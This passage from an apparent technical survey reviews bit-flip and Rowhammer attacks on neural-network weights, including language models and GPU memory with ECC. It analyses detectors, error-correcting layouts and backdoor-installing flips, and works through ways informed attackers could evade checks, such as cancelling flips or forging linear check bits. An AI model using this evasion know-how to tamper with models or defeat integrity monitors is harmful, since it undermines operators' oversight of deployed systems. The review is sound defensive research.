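*Concurrent weight encoding-based detection for bit-flip attack on neural network accelerators* (2020) presents an earlier check that also covers only sensitive weights. The check is meant to distinguish flips an attacker found by search from random flips, which rarely do harm. *BitFlipScope* (2025) describes what appears to be the same check. It uses a secret key to turn the sensitive weights into a binary code and raises an alarm if this code differs from the stored one in many bits. The alarm doesn't show which weights changed.

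According to the comparison in *HASHTAG*, this earlier check detected 96% of attacks on ResNet-20 with 12% false alarms. On ResNet-34 and MobileNet it detected all attacks, with 4% and 6% false alarms. Intact weights should always produce the same code, so the false alarms presumably came from models with harmless random flips. Tolerating such flips reduces false alarms, but an attacker who knows how the check works could then change some weights unnoticed.

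The same paper's report that the Pearson hash is 175 to 183 times faster than RADAR's check should be read with caution, because it measures each check's time as a share of the model's own running time. ResNet-20 took 662 milliseconds to run on the processor used for the hash but only 66 in RADAR's simulation, so the same delay would look ten times smaller for the hash. The hash also skipped more than half of the layers.

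### What an informed attacker has to know

Li and colleagues tested an attacker who knows that the check adds up weights but not which weights form a group. For each of the ten flips found by search, this attacker adds another in the opposite direction. As the table above shows, the extra flips hid many of the original ones when groups consisted of neighbouring weights. Interleaving usually put the two flips of a pair in different groups, so they no longer cancelled.

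Li and colleagues suggest hiding the spacing between the weights of a group, but in all their experiments the spacing equals the group size, with an offset of 3. Anyone who has read the paper and knows the group size can reproduce that layout. A secret spacing would help, but a layer of 2,359,296 weights allows at most that many spacings, equivalent to a key of about 21 bits.

The second secret used by Li and colleagues is a 16-bit mask, which determines whether each weight is added or subtracted in the sum. The mask repeats within a group of 512 weights, so many pairs of weights are certain to get the same sign. An attacker who knows the groups can therefore tell, without knowing the mask, that opposite flips in such a pair will cancel. Li and colleagues report no test with an attacker who knows the groups.

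An attacker can also avoid the top bit. On ResNet-20, causing similar damage this way takes about 30 flips in second-highest bits instead of 10 in top bits. If the 30 flips fall in different groups and the check catches each with probability one half, the chance of no alarm is about one in a billion. But the check repairs only the groups that raise an alarm, so about 15 flips stay in the model. An attacker who knows the groups can do better by calculating each group's sum in advance and using only flips that keep that sum in the same band.

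Li and colleagues propose adding a third signature bit to close this gap. This makes the bands 64 wide, so the check catches any single flip in the top two bits. By the same calculation, it would still miss half of the flips in the third bit, although an attacker would need more of those flips.

*HASHTAG* describes an attacker who knows the hash function and which layers it covers, and lacks only the signatures and the secret order of the weights. The attack in its experiments doesn't use all of this knowledge. An attacker who did could avoid the hashed layers, which on ResNet18 would leave 19 of the 21 layers to target. The experiments don't show how many flips this would take. Avoiding the most sensitive layers may increase the number, but Hector and colleagues found a network in which restricting the search to one layer reduced it.

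The secret order may also be easy to guess. In the paper's example, the hash runs through the four dimensions of a convolutional layer in an unusual sequence, and there are only 24 possible sequences. A properly random order would be much harder to guess, but about one blind attempt in 256 would still pass the 8-bit signature check.

### The same flips under two layouts

In a 2026 preprint, Rahaman and colleagues measured the value of a secret layout more directly. They applied the same flips, found by a search, to the same model twice, changing only how the weights were grouped into codewords. Each codeword covered the top four bits of 24 weights and could correct four flips. The public layout grouped neighbouring weights, while the keyed layout used a secret key to shuffle each layer's protected weights before grouping them.

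On ResNet-18 with ten classes, 500 flips put more than four errors into each of 22 codewords in the public layout, and one of these had 14. In the keyed layout, no codeword had more than three errors, so the code could repair them all. The table gives the results for all six models. The code covered 10% of the weights in each model.

| Model | Classes | Overloaded codewords, public layout | Overloaded codewords, keyed layout | Accuracy, public layout | Accuracy, keyed layout |
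|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10 | 22 | 0 | 10.1% | 94.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | 14 | 0 | 35.0% | 94.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 100 | 26 | 0 | 1.2% | 75.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 100 | 49 | 0 | 0.9% | 75.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 1,000 | 14 | 0 | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 1,000 | 9 | 5 | 1.7% | 81.9% |

The fifth row shows the case where flips outside the covered weights ruined the model. The last row contains an error in the original data. The paper lists five overloaded codewords in the keyed layout, but it also gives a maximum of two flips in any codeword, and the code can correct four, so none should be overloaded.

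Shuffling works well as long as there are many more codewords than flips. For a model with 1,000 codewords, Rahaman and colleagues estimate that an attacker who doesn't know the layout needs about 400 flips to overload a codeword, compared with five when the layout is public. But the key shuffles weights only within a layer, so flips in a small layer are spread over few codewords.

MobileNet-V2 with ten classes shows this limit. The attack put all 500 flips into the last layer, which in the usual version of this network has 12,800 weights, or about 533 codewords. That is nearly one flip per codeword, so chance alone should give one or two codewords more than four flips. In the experiment, the keyed layout reduced the number of codewords with more than four flips from 42 to one, which had five.

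### Detecting errors that the code can't repair

For language models, Rahaman and colleagues use their strongest code, which corrects up to 12 flips in a codeword of 12 weights. Sign flips alone can't overload it, so an attacker has to flip a second bit in at least one weight. The researchers tested this attack on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, for attackers with three levels of knowledge. The table gives the model's perplexity after the code has attempted a repair, compared with 17.65 for the intact model.

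| Flips | Public layout | Keyed layout, attacker lacks the key | Keyed layout, attacker has the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 18.1 | 17.65 | 18.4 |
| 65 | 28.0 | 17.65 | 34.9 |
| 130 | 48.1 | 17.65 | 50.4 |
| 260 | 769 | 17.65 | 137 |
| 650 | 37,635 | 17.65 | 1,170 |
| 1,300 | 93,819 | 17.65 | 312,778 |

The undefended model reached a perplexity of 11,935 after 26 flips. Rahaman and colleagues estimate that an attacker needs 23 times as many flips to reach that perplexity even with the public layout. They also point out that at 650 flips, an attacker with the key does less damage than one facing the public layout. However, the attacker with the key does more damage at 1,300 flips and slightly more at 13 to 130. A defender who loses the key is therefore in roughly the same position as one using a public layout.

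The code detected the errors in all of these attacks, including those it couldn't repair. It can do this because each codeword has 88 check bits for only 48 data bits, which in a code of this type means that no two settings of the data bits share the same check bits. As long as the check bits are intact, any change to the data bits causes a mismatch, however many bits flip and whatever the attacker knows. An operator who stops the model at the first alarm would therefore be safe from every attack in the table, but one who relies on automatic repair would not.

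SilentStriker, a published attack on language models, makes answers wrong but keeps them fluent so that the attack is harder to notice. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 160 flips lowered the score on a multiple-choice knowledge test from 70% to 37%. The code, which covered 60% of the weights in this experiment, also detected these flips and restored all the affected weights, as it did on three other models.

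### Flips outside the protected bits

The check bits also need protection, but most of the *SANAI* experiments assume that no errors occur in the less sensitive layers that hold them. Rahaman and colleagues consider this suitable for Rowhammer. The assumption seems optimistic for a deliberate attack, because these layers are in the same weight memory, and an attacker who can flip chosen bits in one layer may be able to do so in another.

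The experiments included random errors in both the weights and the check bits. With 12% of the bits flipped, a ten-class ResNet-18 kept 89.3% accuracy, compared with 93.1% when the check bits were intact. Storing the check bits in sequence instead of scattering them with the key reduced accuracy to 78.8%. The paper reports no attack aimed at the check bits.

Coverage mattered even more in the language-model experiments. Ten sign flips found by a search reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on the knowledge test from 71% to 27%, close to guessing. When the code covered 10% or 20% of the weights, none of the ten flips was in a protected layer, and the score stayed at 27%. At 30% coverage, all ten were in protected layers, and the repair restored the score to 71%.

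Which layers a code covers can matter more than how many it covers. When Rahaman and colleagues ranked the layers of Qwen2-0.5B by the size of their weights, covering 40% of the weights included none of the ten flips. When they ranked the layers by gradients, 10% coverage was enough to include all ten. A defender who has tested the code only with random flips could easily choose the wrong ranking.

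Their adaptive attacker doesn't exploit this weakness. It evaluates possible flips on the repaired model, but it can flip only sign bits in a small part of the most fragile layer, and the code covers that entire layer. So the attack was bound to fail, even with 1.17 million flips on the Llama model. A better test would let the attacker choose among the layers that the code doesn't cover.

The main hardware checker in *SANAI* avoids most of these gaps by reading every weight. It divides the weights into blocks of 16 in the order the chip loads them, and covers all 128 bits in each block except two lowest-order bits. The code has a minimum distance of 5, so it detects any combination of up to four flips in the bits it covers.

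This checker XORs the check bits with a secret bit stream to prevent forgery. Rahaman and colleagues argue that an attacker who doesn't know the secret can't forge the check bits, even if they know where the bits are stored. But the code is linear, so an attacker can flip weight bits and the matching check bits without knowing the secret, as in the attack on WEP's encrypted CRC.

Against an informed attacker, the checker's protection therefore comes from its minimum distance. To evade detection, the attacker must flip at least five bits in the same block of 16 weights, in positions that together form a valid codeword. The memory must also have a cell that can flip in the right direction at each of those positions.

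## Checks that watch behaviour instead of stored bits

A check on stored weights can't detect flips in places it doesn't read, such as the program that runs the model. Chen, Yuan and colleagues, in *BITSHIELD* (2025), compiled 13 image classifiers into standalone programs and flipped every bit of their code, one at a time. On average, 2.88% of the code bits could each reduce the model to guessing when flipped alone.

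Behavioural checks can react to such flips, but they must distinguish a flip's effects from an intact model's ordinary mistakes.

### A second opinion from a smaller model

DeepDyve, which Yu Li and colleagues published in 2020, runs a much smaller model beside the main one and raises an alarm when their answers differ. Because the second model is small, it adds little computation. *ObfusBFA* reports an increase of 9.1% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes.

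The small model is also less accurate, so the two will sometimes disagree when there is no fault. If the main model is right on 95% of inputs and the small one on 90%, they disagree on between 5% and 15% of them. When they disagree, DeepDyve runs the main model again and accepts the second answer. A false alarm adds one extra run. If a brief fault in the calculation caused the error, the second run will normally correct it.

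Abumandour and colleagues tested DeepDyve against their attack CoarseHammer, which flips any bits it can reach in a model's high-precision numbers. DeepDyve flagged over 96% of inputs after the attack, but it couldn't restore the correct outputs. The flips were still in memory when the main model ran a second time, so it repeated its errors.

An operator who counts the alarms would still notice an attack like this almost at once. With a normal disagreement rate of 10%, 20 inputs produce about two alarms, but after CoarseHammer they would produce about 19. A high count means something is wrong with the answers, but not necessarily that anyone has tampered with the model, because a dirty camera lens could also make the two models disagree more often. A flip that changes hardly any answers leaves the count almost unchanged, even though the stored model is no longer the one the operator released.

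### Test inputs that react to small changes

Comparing a model's answers with its own earlier answers is a more direct test for tampering. The operator records the intact model's answers to a fixed set of inputs and runs the same inputs again later. Any difference is suspicious, even if the old answer was wrong. If flips have changed a share $c$ of all answers, $n$ randomly chosen test inputs will reveal at least one changed answer with probability $1-(1-c)^n$. With 100 inputs, the probability is 87% if the flips changed 2% of answers, but only 10% if they changed 0.1%.

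Choosing the test inputs well makes a flip more likely to be detected. Suppose a tiny classifier answers A if $0.5x_1 - 0.39x_2$ is positive and B otherwise, and a flip in the lowest bit changes −0.39 to −0.40. For the input (1, 0.2), the score moves from 0.422 to 0.420 and the answer is still A. For (1, 1.27), it moves from about 0.005 to −0.008, so the answer changes to B and reveals the flip, even though the flip does practically no harm.

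He, Zhang and Lee developed this idea in *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They adjust ordinary-looking inputs $x$ to maximize

$$\left\|\frac{\partial f(W,x)}{\partial W}\right\|^2,$$

which measures how strongly the output $f$ reacts to small changes in the weights $W$. A weight has no effect on an input for which its neuron is inactive, so they select a set of inputs that together activate as many neurons as possible. They report detecting over 99% of altered models with fewer than ten test inputs. Most of those alterations came from retraining or compressing the model, which changes far more weights than a dozen bit flips do.

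False alarms shouldn't occur as long as the intact model always gives the same input the same label. However, tiny rounding differences between runs are most likely to change the labels of inputs close to the boundary between two answers, so the operator has to leave some margin.

The set of recorded answers works like a short signature. Ten inputs with ten possible labels allow 10¹⁰ combinations, about as many as a 33-bit signature, so a huge number of altered models give the same ten answers. The set also lacks the protection of a cryptographic hash, because an attacker who has the test inputs can limit the search to flips that leave the answers unchanged. Against an informed attacker, the method therefore depends on keeping the inputs secret and making them look like normal traffic.

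### Neurons planted as bait

In *NeuroPots*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2023) try to influence which bits an attacker will choose. They multiply the outputs of a few chosen neurons by a factor $\gamma$ and divide the weights applied to those outputs by the same factor. For example, a neuron with output 2 and a following weight of 0.3 contributes 0.6 to the next layer. With $\gamma = 3$, the output becomes 6 and the weight becomes 0.1, so the contribution is still 0.6.

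A flip now does more damage. With a step size of 0.01, flipping the weight's sign bit changes the weight by 1.28, which shifts the next layer's input by 7.68 instead of 2.56. The gradient for that weight also triples, so an attacker using a gradient search tends to choose it. The defender only has to check the weights attached to these "honey neurons", by comparing their sums with stored values.

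The alarm therefore comes from checking stored weights, and the change in behaviour steers the attacker towards those weights. As with other checks that sum weights, false alarms shouldn't occur, but flips in opposite directions can cancel out and go undetected.

Liu and colleagues tested six models with three standard attacks, running each attack 50 times on each model. They also tested four attackers who know the method but not which neurons are bait. One, for example, avoids the bits with the steepest gradients, and another repeats the search 50 times and avoids the neurons that the search keeps selecting. The check detected all seven kinds of attack in every trial. With 50 trials per attack and model, the 5.8% upper limit on the miss rate applies here too.

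Detection is easier than repair because a single flip in the honey weights is enough to raise the alarm. In three sample attacks on VGG-16, 10 of 13 flips, 6 of 6 and 6 of 10 hit honey weights. After an alarm, the defender restores those weights from a protected copy, while flips elsewhere stay in the model. This repair brought accuracy back to within three percentage points of the original in 90% of standard bit-flip attacks, but in 75% of attacks that avoided the most active neurons.

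Even without an attack, the bait lowered MobileNet-V2's accuracy by up to 1.9 points and added between 1.1% and 9.7% to the running time of the six models. It also makes the model more fragile, so a defender who fails to act on the alarm is worse off than without the bait. DeepHammer, one of the standard attacks, needed an average of 16 flips to reduce the normal ResNet-20 to guessing, but only five with the bait in place.

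An attacker who knows where the honey neurons are can avoid them. Liu and colleagues therefore also make other sensitive neurons less sensitive, so that flipping bits elsewhere does little damage. On ResNet-20, a fully informed attacker then needed between 82 and 243 flips, depending on how many neurons the defender had altered, compared with 14 on the normal model. The detector catches none of these attacks, so the defence helps only by increasing the number of flips needed.

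### Watching how the model reaches its answer

The defence designed by Chen and colleagues examines every answer while the model is running. A classifier's output $y$ is a list of probabilities, one for each class. The check compares it with a list $u$ in which all classes are equally likely, as in a pure guess, using a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

$$D = \sum_i u_i \log\frac{u_i}{y_i}.$$

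It then computes the gradient of $D$ with respect to the weights and adds up the absolute values of its entries. The sum, $g$, indicates how strongly the weights would have to change to turn the answer back into a guess. Chen and colleagues found that computing the gradient for the last layer alone is enough, which saves time.

Before release, they record the smallest, average and largest $g$ on the training data and widen this range by a factor $e$:

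$$L = g_{\min} - e\,(g_{\text{avg}} - g_{\min}), \qquad U = g_{\max} + e\,(g_{\max} - g_{\text{avg}}).$$

If the training values run from 10 to 60 with an average of 30, the default $e = 0.3$ gives a permitted range of 4 to 69. Any answer whose $g$ falls outside this range raises an alarm.

With this setting, Chen and colleagues saw no false alarms on the test images for either of the two models they examined. Without the extra margin, one of the models raised an alarm on 0.2% of its test images. They also tested the models on unfamiliar kinds of pictures, such as handwritten digits for a model trained on photographs. At the default setting, 1.32% of these triggered an alarm in one model and 0.01% in the other. The whole defence added 2.47% to the running time on average, and 8.22% for a model with 1,000 classes.

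The attackers in the experiments knew the model and the defence. Chen and colleagues simulated memory with different numbers of flippable cells and counted an attack as successful if it lowered accuracy by at least 3% without an alarm or a crash.

| Outcome | Attacks on weights | Attacks on code |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker found no usable flips | 88 | 2,346 |
| Gradient check raised an alarm | 2,225 | 1,254 |
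| Code checksum stopped the program | 0 | 1,257 |
| Accuracy fell by less than 3% | 0 | 143 |
| Attack succeeded | 187 | 0 |
| Total | 2,500 | 5,000 |

The headline figure of 97.51% is the share of all 7,500 attempts that failed. It combines attacks on code and attacks on weights, which had very different results, and twice as many attempts targeted code. Attacks on weights succeeded 7.48% of the time on average, and between 1.2% and 24.8% depending on the model. The 97.51% also counts attacks that were never launched as successes for the defence. The check detected 92.2% of the 2,412 weight attacks that were launched.

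The attacker avoided the bits with the most influence on $g$ and excluded more of them after each detection. When the attacker could exclude up to 90%, the success rate rose to 15.29%. After successful attacks, the models still got a little over half their answers right on average, so the check limited the damage even when it did not detect the attack.

### Protecting the check's own code

An ordinary checksum ends in a comparison, and Chen and colleagues show that a single flip in the code can make the program skip it. They therefore make the gradient check depend on the code being intact. The program scrambles some of the numbers the check needs by XORing them with a reference checksum, computed when the model was compiled. It then unscrambles them with a checksum of the current code. For example, if the number is 0101 and the reference checksum is 0011, scrambling gives 0110, and XORing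 with 0011 again restores 0101. If an altered program has the checksum 1011 instead, the result is 1101, and the check uses the wrong number. Enough wrong numbers push $g$ out of its permitted range. The compiler spreads the scrambling across many instructions, so there is no single comparison to skip.

Ordinary checksum comparisons before each layer give an additional early warning and stop the program when they fail. They caught about half of the detected attacks on code, and the gradient check caught the rest (see table).

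None of the simulated attackers found enough flippable cells to tamper with the scrambling, though that result depends on the memory as well as the design. Chen and colleagues use Adler-32, a close relative of the Fletcher checksum, which offers no cryptographic protection. Some combinations of flips therefore leave the checksum unchanged, but a successful attack would also need the program to keep running and give wrong answers. The attackers in the experiments didn't search for such combinations, so the zero in the table is little evidence of how well the check would detect an attacker who does.

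### Flips that leave ordinary behaviour intact

Targeted attacks are harder for all of these checks to detect because they leave most of the model's answers correct. Some change the answer to one particular input. Others install a backdoor, which makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever an input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of a picture.

An attacker can change a model's behaviour with only a few bit flips. In *Aegis*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) cite an attack called TA-LBF that changes a ResNet-18's answer to a chosen photograph with fewer than eight flips on average. They also installed a backdoor in a smaller network by flipping ten bits in real memory, and the network then gave the attacker's label to 77.8% of inputs with the trigger. *ROBBIN*, a backdoor attack from August 2026, succeeded on nearly 90% of triggered inputs while normal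 accuracy stayed above 83%. *TFL* (2026) extends targeted bit flips to language models.

An accuracy test on ordinary inputs is poor at detecting such attacks because it contains neither the trigger nor the chosen input. Adding more ordinary inputs doesn't help, because the attacker searched for bit flips that preserve the model's behaviour on them. The test can only detect side effects. According to Wang and colleagues, one backdoor attack, ProFlip, lowers normal accuracy by about two percentage points. On a fresh sample of 1,000 pictures, the measured accuracy of a 90% accurate model varies by about that much by chance. For a language model, a standard set of test questions covers an even smaller share of what users might ask.

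The four checks respond differently to a targeted attack. In DeepDyve, the unaltered small model may well disagree with the main model on the triggered input. But this alarm is one among many ordinary ones, and rerunning the main model produces the attacker's answer again. Sensitive test inputs have a better chance of detecting the attack, because the model's outputs on them change when its weights change, whether or not its ordinary answers do.

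The bait in *NeuroPots* also caught all the attacks made with T-BFA, a targeted method, because T-BFA uses the same kind of gradient search to find its flips. Liu and colleagues didn't test attacks that search differently or that design a trigger together with the flips.

Chen and colleagues left out T-BFA, arguing that it faces tighter limits on which bits it can flip. They expect their check to catch any flip that changes an answer. A short calculation gives reason to doubt this for flips in the last layer. If that layer is an ordinary fully connected one and $h$ is the list of activations entering it, the gradient has a simple form:

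$$g = \|h\|_1 \cdot \|y-u\|_1 ,$$

where the bars stand for the sum of absolute values. The first factor doesn't depend on the last layer's weights at all. With ten classes, the second is $2(p - 0.1)$ if the top class has probability $p$ and every other class is below 0.1. An answer given with 99% confidence therefore yields 1.78, whichever class it names.

If flips in the last layer change a confident "stop sign" into an equally confident "speed limit", $g$ stays the same and the check raises no alarm. TA-LBF comes close to this case because it flips bits only in the last layer and needs no trigger. A backdoor trigger changes the input and may raise $h$ enough for the check to detect it. Computing the gradient for earlier layers as well might allow the check to detect the flips it misses, but would increase the running time.

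### How far the informed attackers went

Two defences reduce the damage from bit flips without detecting it, and how well they perform in a test depends heavily on the design of the attack. The first builds on an earlier network design called SDN, which adds small classifiers after several layers. If one of these classifiers is confident enough, the model uses its answer and skips the remaining layers. Flips in the last layer therefore do not affect inputs that exit early.

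SDN works fairly well against attackers who ignore the extra exits. Wang and colleagues also tested it against an attacker whose search takes every exit's answer into account. They ran the same test on their own design, Aegis, which randomly selects the exits it may use for each input. The table gives the attack success rates for VGG-16 on images in 100 classes, with a limit of 50 flips.

| Attack | No defence | SDN, standard attack | SDN, adaptive attack | Aegis, standard attack | Aegis, adaptive attack |
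|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBT (backdoor) | 65.9% | 53.8% | 85.9% | 10.6% | 44.8% |
| TA-LBF (one input) | 56.4% | 19.4% | 78.2% | 4.4% | 44.8% |
| ProFlip (backdoor) | 80.0% | 64.9% | 92.4% | 20.3% | 33.7% |

On this model, the adaptive attacks succeeded more often with SDN than with no defence. More than 75% of inputs left through the same three exits, which gave the attacker obvious targets. SDN still helped on a ResNet-32 with ten classes, where adaptive TBT succeeded 37.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% without a defence.

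Aegis did better, but its results against the standard attacks greatly understate how often an informed attacker would succeed. For TA-LBF, the attack success rate in the table rises tenfold when the attacker is informed. The tests also assume that the attacker can't predict Aegis's random choices, and they don't consider repeated attempts. Aegis draws new exits for every input, so an attacker whose picture fails can submit it again. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, the attacker would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

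*ObfusBFA* inserts dummy layers and neurons to move the real weights to unpredictable places in memory. The paper's adaptive attacker knows the method but not the new layout, so it also flips bits up to 11 places on either side of each original target. This attack is hardly stronger than the standard one. With T-BFA on ResNet-20, its success rate against the defence was zero, compared with 8.16% for the standard attack. For most other combinations of attack and model, widening the range made almost no difference.

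If an attack does no better after taking the defence into account, that is weak evidence that the defence can resist informed attackers. The more serious threat is an attacker who has learned the layout. *ObfusBFA* assumes this won't happen, relying on secrecy and on a new layout every few minutes. Liu and colleagues went further by testing an attacker who knew every detail of their defence. They found that this attacker could avoid their detector altogether, even though it had a perfect record against the other seven attacks.

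## Attacks on real memory with error correction

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers wrote the altered bits into memory themselves. An attacker who has to flip bits in physical memory has less choice, because only some cells flip. Physical memory also often has an error-correcting code, which checks each value as the processor reads it. NVIDIA has tested how such codes handle natural faults in a graphics card's memory, and university researchers have tested them against Rowhammer.

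### Natural faults under a neutron beam

Neutrons from cosmic rays flip bits in memory far too rarely to study the pattern by waiting, so engineers place the hardware in an intense neutron beam. *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM*, a study from NVIDIA's research division, reports such a test on a graphics processor built for large computing systems, which used a type of memory called HBM2.

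The beam also damaged some cells, making them fail on and off, which wouldn't happen at natural radiation levels. These errors would make the estimate of natural error patterns wrong, so the study explains how to recognize them and remove them from the results.

When a natural fault flipped several bits, the flipped bits tended to lie close together, which the researchers attribute to the internal structure of the memory. These clusters are a serious problem for ordinary ECC, which can miss three or more flips in a codeword. The researchers designed new codes around the clusters. Compared with ordinary ECC, the best new code reduced the risk of silent corruption by up to five orders of magnitude and the number of errors the hardware can't repair by a factor of up to 7.87.

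These improvements are averaged over natural faults. Suppose 90% of faults flip one bit, 9.9% flip a cluster, and 0.1% flip bits scattered across the codeword. An old code fails silently on a quarter of the clusters and half of the scattered patterns, or about 2.5% of all faults. A new code detects every cluster but still misses half of the scattered patterns, or 0.05% of all faults. The new code is 50 times better against radiation but no better against an attacker who can produce scattered flips.

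The codes in the study need no more check bits than the one they replace, so the number of valid codewords stays the same. A redesign therefore can't reduce the number of bit-flip patterns that turn one codeword into another. It can only change which patterns do so, and for natural faults the right choice is patterns that neutrons rarely produce.

The codes that let some server memory survive the loss of a whole chip are hard to use with graphics processors, which fetch each piece of data from a single memory device. According to the NVIDIA study, correcting the failure of a full device would require too much overhead.

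### ECC in servers

After the discovery of Rowhammer, many researchers expected ECC to prevent attackers from using it to take over a computer, leaving them able only to crash it. An attacker would have to flip exactly the right set of bits to produce another valid codeword, which seemed extremely unlikely. Most attempts would end in a correction or an uncorrectable error.

Cojocar and colleagues tested this expectation in 2019 on four server processors, one from AMD and three from Intel. The manufacturers don't publish their error-correcting codes, so the researchers first worked them out from the hardware's behaviour. Their attack, ECCploit, got past the codes on a variety of systems. They assumed that the attacker was a local user without special privileges or access to the error logs, and that the system handled ECC errors correctly. ECC made attacks considerably harder because far fewer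 combinations of flips were usable, but reliable attacks were still possible.

An ordinary program could tell when the hardware had corrected a flip, even though the corrected data looked normal. An attacker could therefore learn which cells flip before trying to defeat the error-correcting code, contrary to the expectation that each attempt would be a random guess. Keeping the code's design secret didn't help much either, since the researchers recovered it.

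Some systems were easier to attack than the experiment assumed. An uncorrectable error should stop the machine, but several systems didn't stop immediately, so the altered data stayed in use after the hardware had detected the error. A graphics card showed a similar delay seven years later.

### One flip, and a fix that worked

Rowhammer is harder to carry out on graphics cards because their memory is slower to access than a processor's main memory and refreshes more often. GPUHammer, published in 2025, still produced eight bit flips in four memory banks of an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. A bank is a section of a memory chip, and four banks on this card hold half a gigabyte.

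Lin and colleagues attacked five image classifiers whose weights were stored as 16-bit floating-point numbers. A single bit flip reduced each model's accuracy to below 1%, in the worst case from 80% to 0.1%. The attack flipped the top exponent bit of a weight, which in this format changes 0.5 to 32,768.

The attacker and victim in this test took turns running programs on the same card, as customers of some cloud services do. Each of the eight flips was in a different codeword, so ECC could correct them all. NVIDIA recommended turning ECC on, which can slow a model by up to 10% and takes up 6.25% of the card's memory. The Hacker News (2025) also quoted the company as saying that the risk depends on the memory device, the platform and the settings.

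The advice was correct for this attack, but eight separate flips are almost no evidence of how often two will land in the same 16-byte unit. Four banks contain about 33.6 million of these units. If eight flips fall at random, the chance that any two share a unit is about one in 1.2 million. A test with so few flips would have looked equally clean whether or not the code could handle more than one flip per unit.

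### From eight flips to hundreds of thousands

Several teams soon produced more flips. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reported that by 3 April 2026, researchers had presented three new attacks that used flips in graphics memory to take control of the host computer. Sims reported in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that one team, from the University of North Carolina and Georgia Tech, believed ECC only slows such attacks. No one had yet shown this on a graphics card.

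Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, provided the demonstration. Two of the researchers had led the GPUHammer work. Their comparison for the A6000 with ECC off, using the figures from each attack's own paper, shows how quickly the estimates changed:

| Attack | Flips per bank | Flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 2.0 | 16 |
| GeForge (2026) | 2.2 | 18 |
| GPUBreach (2026) | 5.6 | 45 |
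| GDDRHammer (2026) | 94.8 | 758 |
| GPUThor (2026) | 14,311 | 114,488 |

The GPUThor paper's abstract claims 500 to 23,500 times more flips than earlier attacks. Those ratios compare GPUThor on an A5000, the most vulnerable card in the study, with older attacks on an A6000. On the A6000, GPUThor produced about 150 times as many flips as GDDRHammer. When Lin and colleagues reran GPUHammer on their own cards, GPUThor produced 143 times as many flips as GPUHammer on the A5000 and 2,602 times as many on the A6000.

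The main experiment used four NVIDIA Ampere workstation cards with GDDR6 memory. The researchers attacked four banks on each card for 24 hours per bank, again with ECC off. They found about 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte, extrapolated from the quarter or half gigabyte that the four banks hold. The strongest comparable attack on ordinary main memory had reached 550,000.

They then counted how many flips fell within the same 16 bytes, the amount of data that they believe one codeword protects. They found 387 units with two flips and two with three. These counts are close to what chance would produce. If $n$ flips fall independently on $U$ units, the expected number of pairs is about

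$$\frac{n^2}{2U}.$$

| Card | Flips in four banks | Pairs expected by chance | Double flips found | Triple flips found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A4000 | 18,192 | 10 | 13 | 0 |
| A4500 | 18,756 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| A5000 | 94,389 | 266 | 306 | 2 |
| A6000 | 57,247 | 49 | 53 | 0 |

The small excess could come from some banks flipping more easily than others. The same model predicts about 0.5 triple flips on the A5000, so finding two isn't surprising.

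The expected number of pairs grows with the square of the number of flips, so 2,602 times as many flips on the A6000 means almost seven million times as many pairs. ECC corrected GPUHammer's flips because there were so few of them, so that result should not be taken as a property of the error-correcting code.

The chance pattern also differs from the clusters under the neutron beam, though the comparison is rough because the two experiments used different types of memory. A code whose advantage comes from detecting neighbouring flips can't be expected to keep all of it against flips scattered like these.

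### With error correction on

Some press reports describe these counts as results with ECC on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, for example, gives the 387 double and two triple errors under that heading, and states that the attack takes over the host computer with ECC on for all four cards. According to the paper, three of the cards belonged to a cloud provider that didn't let customers turn ECC on. The researchers had the A6000 in their own laboratory and tested only that card with ECC on.

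That test covered four banks and produced 94 errors that the hardware reported as uncorrectable, plus one silent error. The reported errors averaged 23.5 per bank per day, or about one an hour, though The Next Web and CyberInsider both give one every two hours. The researchers estimate one every 20 minutes for the A5000, but they couldn't test it.

The silent error was three flips in one codeword. As in the small code worked through earlier, the decoder treated them as a single flip elsewhere. It flipped a fourth bit, and the program continued. The card's error count recorded this as an ordinary corrected error.

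Even when the hardware reported an error, the data ended up with more wrong bits than the attack had flipped, apparently because the hardware attempted a repair before reporting the error. The affected data had between 2 and 13 wrong bits, about five on average.

NVIDIA doesn't publish the card's error-correcting code, so the researchers inferred it from these errors. They concluded that one check byte protects each 16 bytes of data, with the usual guarantee of correcting any single flip and detecting any two. These claims can't all be exactly right, because eight check bits can give that guarantee only for a codeword of at most 128 bits, and 16 bytes plus a check byte make 136. Either the card arranges its check bits differently, or it silently miscorrects some double flips as if they were single ones. Classifying all 387 double flips as reportable therefore assumes that the code detects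 every double flip.

The number of double flips in the first experiment didn't predict the number of errors in the second well either. The A6000 had 53 double flips with ECC off but 94 reported errors with it on. Flips depend partly on the data stored in neighbouring rows, and the guessed 16-byte units may not match the real codewords.

### Why a rate of 99.5% didn't stop the attack

Counted in different units, ECC's performance looks excellent:

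| What is counted | Flips from | Corrected or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped bits | four cards, ECC off | 188,578 of 188,584 (99.997%) |
| Units with two or three flips | four cards, ECC off | 387 of 389 (99.5%) |
| Codewords with errors beyond repair | A6000, ECC on | 94 of 95 (98.9%) |

The rates with ECC off are predictions, because no error-correcting code was running to report errors. They assume that the code corrects all single flips, reports all double flips and misses all triple flips. The rate with ECC on was measured, but it is based on one miss in 95 errors, so the true miss rate could be as high as about 5%.

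A future attack that flips more bits could also lower the detection rate, even with the same code. If flips fall at random, the ratio of triple to double flips is about $n/3U$, so twice as many flips would double the silent share.

These rates also don't give the probability that an attack succeeds. The researchers spent about four days identifying suitable flips in advance, without setting off the alarm, and the attack itself then took less than two minutes. If they had triggered errors blindly, and the operator had removed the card after the first alarm, they would have had about one chance in 95 of getting the silent error first.

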